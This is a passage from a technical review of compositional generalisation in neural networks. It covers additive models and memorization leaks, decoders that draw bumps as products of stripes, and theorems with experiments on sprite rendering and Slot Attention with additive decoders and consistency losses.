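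For two components, the model's output on a training example has the form

f(colour, shape) = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₁₂(colour, shape)

The last term lets the model memorise any value for a pair it has seen, so the model can fit training data from any rule. For a new pair, this term is missing, and the prediction is just f₁ + f₂.

This rules out some simple kinds of reasoning. Suppose A and B are equivalent, C and D are equivalent, and the two groups differ. The model should score equivalent pairs 1 and other pairs 0. If all the pairs below are new, an additive model must satisfy

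f(A, B) + f(C, D) = f(A, D) + f(C, B)

The left side should be 2 and the right side 0, so no additive model can get all four pairs right. An additive model can still learn to rank items, because it can give each item a value and compare the values by subtraction.

#### Errors when addition is correct

Even when the true rule is addition, the model may get new pairs wrong. Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest squared weights, which spreads the answer over all the available features, including those specific to particular training pairs. A new pair lacks the contribution from those pair-specific features. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak.

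They calculate its size for a task that adds two numbers whose values average zero. The training data contain every pair in which at least one number belongs to a chosen set of p values, which also average zero. If S is the share of the representation devoted to each single number, the model's predictions on new pairs equal the correct sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

With S = 0.4, each number gets 40% of the representation and the pair gets the remaining 20%. If p = 1, then m is about 0.67, so the model predicts 4.7 for 3 + 4. With p = 3, it predicts 6. The error disappears only if S = 0.5, when no part of the representation is specific to pairs.

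The inputs in this calculation are perfectly separated, so the problem comes from later layers. As random ReLU networks get deeper, the share devoted to complete combinations approaches 100%, and a very deep network of this kind becomes a lookup table.

Another error, which they call shortcut bias, comes from gaps in the data. In one task, a context determines which of two features gives the answer. When the researchers left out a large block of feature combinations, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Guessing from the context in the same way was always wrong in the missing block. A model got either every test case right or every one wrong, depending on how strongly its representation encoded combinations.

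Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar errors in trained convolutional networks and vision Transformers. The networks' answers on new sums were compressed towards zero. A larger training set reduced the compression, as did a greater distance between the images that represented the two numbers. On the hardest version of the context task, the networks did worse than chance.

Most networks also learn new features, so the theory's limits do not apply to every network. Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons learned combinations that were not simple sums when trained on enough tasks. The theory still helps explain why studies of disentanglement disagree, since small changes in the architecture or in the data excluded from training can reverse the result.

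### A bump drawn as a product

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies a decoder trained to draw a blurred spot at a given position (x, y). Its input encodes x and y in separate units. The training images include every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in the middle of the picture.

When the bump should have been in the middle, the decoder drew several bumps instead of one. Its output was close to the sum of two pictures, one made from the correct x and an average of the training codes for y, the other from the correct y and an average of the training codes for x. The coordinates also became harder to read linearly in deeper layers, so the decoder had mixed factors that were separate in its input.

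The two-by-two example shows why adding is the wrong approach here. A bump is bright only where a vertical stripe at x and a horizontal stripe at y are both bright, so it is the product of the two stripes. Adding them gives a plus sign instead.

Liang and colleagues found two ways to help. In one, the network first converts each coordinate into its own output-sized picture. They also added two penalties for complicated patterns in these pictures, which encouraged the network to form stripes. Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on training positions but the highest on missing ones. With both, it had the lowest error on missing positions and kept its training error low.

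The other way was to add images of single stripes to the training data. A network trained only on stripes drew plus signs for new positions, as an additive student would. Adding a few bumps from outside the missing region taught it to draw only the intersection. For a picture N pixels wide, the training data needed for 90% accuracy in position grew roughly as N³ with bumps alone, but only as N with stripes and bumps.

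Both methods let the network represent each factor in the space where the factors combine. They also need information that a student of an unfamiliar teacher may lack, either the division into x and y or pictures of each factor alone.

### When the student knows how the parts combine

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* that a model is guaranteed to handle new combinations under certain conditions if the combining function is known. Their student receives the true position, shape, size and colour of two small objects, called sprites, and has to draw both in one image. In training, one sprite varies while the other stays in a fixed configuration. The test covers all combinations.

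The researchers treat the teacher as a set of component functions, φ₁ and φ₂, which draw the individual sprites, and a function C that combines the drawings:

f(z₁, z₂) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the sprites' properties. The student has the same C but learns its own component functions. If it reproduces the training images perfectly, it will also draw every new combination correctly, provided that the data meet two main conditions:

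- **Compositional support:** every configuration of each sprite appears somewhere in training.
- **Sufficient support:** the training images vary enough to reveal each sprite's full effect on the picture.

The theorem also assumes that the functions are smooth and that the student's component drawings match the teacher's at one starting point, though the experiments worked without supplying such a point.

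The proof is easiest to follow when C is addition. The effect of a small change in z₁ then depends only on z₁, so the student can learn it with any second sprite present. Adding up these effects gives φ₁ up to a constant. For other choices of C, the student has to work out each sprite's contribution from C's output.

In the two-by-two example, a student that knows the rule is multiplication can work out the missing 12 from the same three cells. But suppose the red square and red circle are both worth 0, and the blue square is worth 4. Every colour and shape has appeared, but support is not sufficient, because the zeros hide the effect of changing a square to a circle and the fourth cell could have any value. Support is also insufficient when one sprite always covers part of another. The training data must show each part of the covered sprite at least once, for example by changing the position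 of the sprite in front.

The researchers compared a student built this way with a monolithic network of about the same size. The table gives R² for the reconstructed images.

| Training data | Student | Familiar combinations | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all combinations | Monolithic | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Random sample of all combinations | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.957 |
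| One sprite varies at a time | Monolithic | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One sprite varies at a time | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Similar sprites, with wide variation | Compositional | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| Similar sprites, with little variation | Compositional | 0.867 | 0.589 |
| One sprite varies at a time, with a gap in positions | Compositional | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The monolithic network could draw all the combinations when it was trained on a sample of them, so its score of −0.500 reflects a failure to generalise rather than a lack of capacity. The compositional student also failed where the data violated the conditions. When some positions were missing from training, its errors were concentrated at those positions.

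The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. In another version, each sprite's drawing included transparency, so the data could never meet the sufficient support condition. The student still scored 0.979 on all combinations.

### Learning the objects as well

This theorem assumes that the true factors, which the previous section's students were trying to recover, are already available. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its student is an autoencoder that receives only images and has to give each object its own slot in the code.

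The impossibility theorem for unlabelled images doesn't apply because the image generator is restricted. Each pixel may respond to changes in at most one object, and the pixels of an object must share information. The training images must include every configuration of each object, and the set of training combinations must be convex, meaning it has no gaps or dents. If the decoder also lets each pixel depend on only one slot, a student that reconstructs the training images perfectly will separate the objects, but only in combinations it was trained on.

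To extend this to new combinations, the decoder draws each slot separately and adds the drawings:

f̂(z) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂)

The decoder must draw each slot independently of the other, so it also draws new combinations correctly. The encoder may still give those images the wrong code, as Montero and colleagues found.

The researchers therefore add a consistency loss, which resembles the code-recovery loss in Jung and colleagues' recombination method. It is the average squared difference between a recombined code z′ and the code that the encoder recovers from the decoded image:

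‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖²

where ĝ is the encoder. Unlike in Jung and colleagues' method, the additive decoder guarantees that the recombined images are correct. With both the reconstruction error and the consistency loss at zero, the student provably separates the objects in every combination.

The researchers tested these ideas on Slot Attention, a widely used model that assigns objects to slots. Each image contained two sprites that didn't overlap, and training included only combinations of sprites with similar properties. The table gives R² on new combinations for predicting the true properties from the slots and for reconstructing the image. All versions scored 0.99 on familiar combinations.

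| Version of Slot Attention | Properties | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Both, with a fixed starting point for the slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder alone hardly improved the scores. Separate tests showed that the decoder could draw new combinations, so the remaining errors came from the encoder. The consistency loss improved the encoder, and reconstruction got much better when Slot Attention's slots no longer started from random values. The researchers didn't test the consistency loss without an additive decoder, so its separate contribution is unknown.

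An additive decoder can't represent interactions between objects, such as one hiding another or casting a shadow on it. Random recombination may also produce impossible scenes, such as one with two backgrounds.

The guarantee covers new combinations of objects but not new combinations of properties within an object. A slot's decoder could fail to draw a square on the right if it had only seen squares on the left. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) found that object-centric models can handle new rotations of a shape if they change the overall arrangement but not the local features.

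A separated code therefore needs a decoder that combines its parts as the teacher does. A student that starts from images also needs an encoder that keeps those parts separate in new combinations. For the missing squares, a decoder that draws a shape and then moves it into position might work, because it could reuse a square learned on the left. Wiedemer and colleagues' 2023 paper similarly suggests that a built-in tolerance to shifts could compensate for positions missing from the data.
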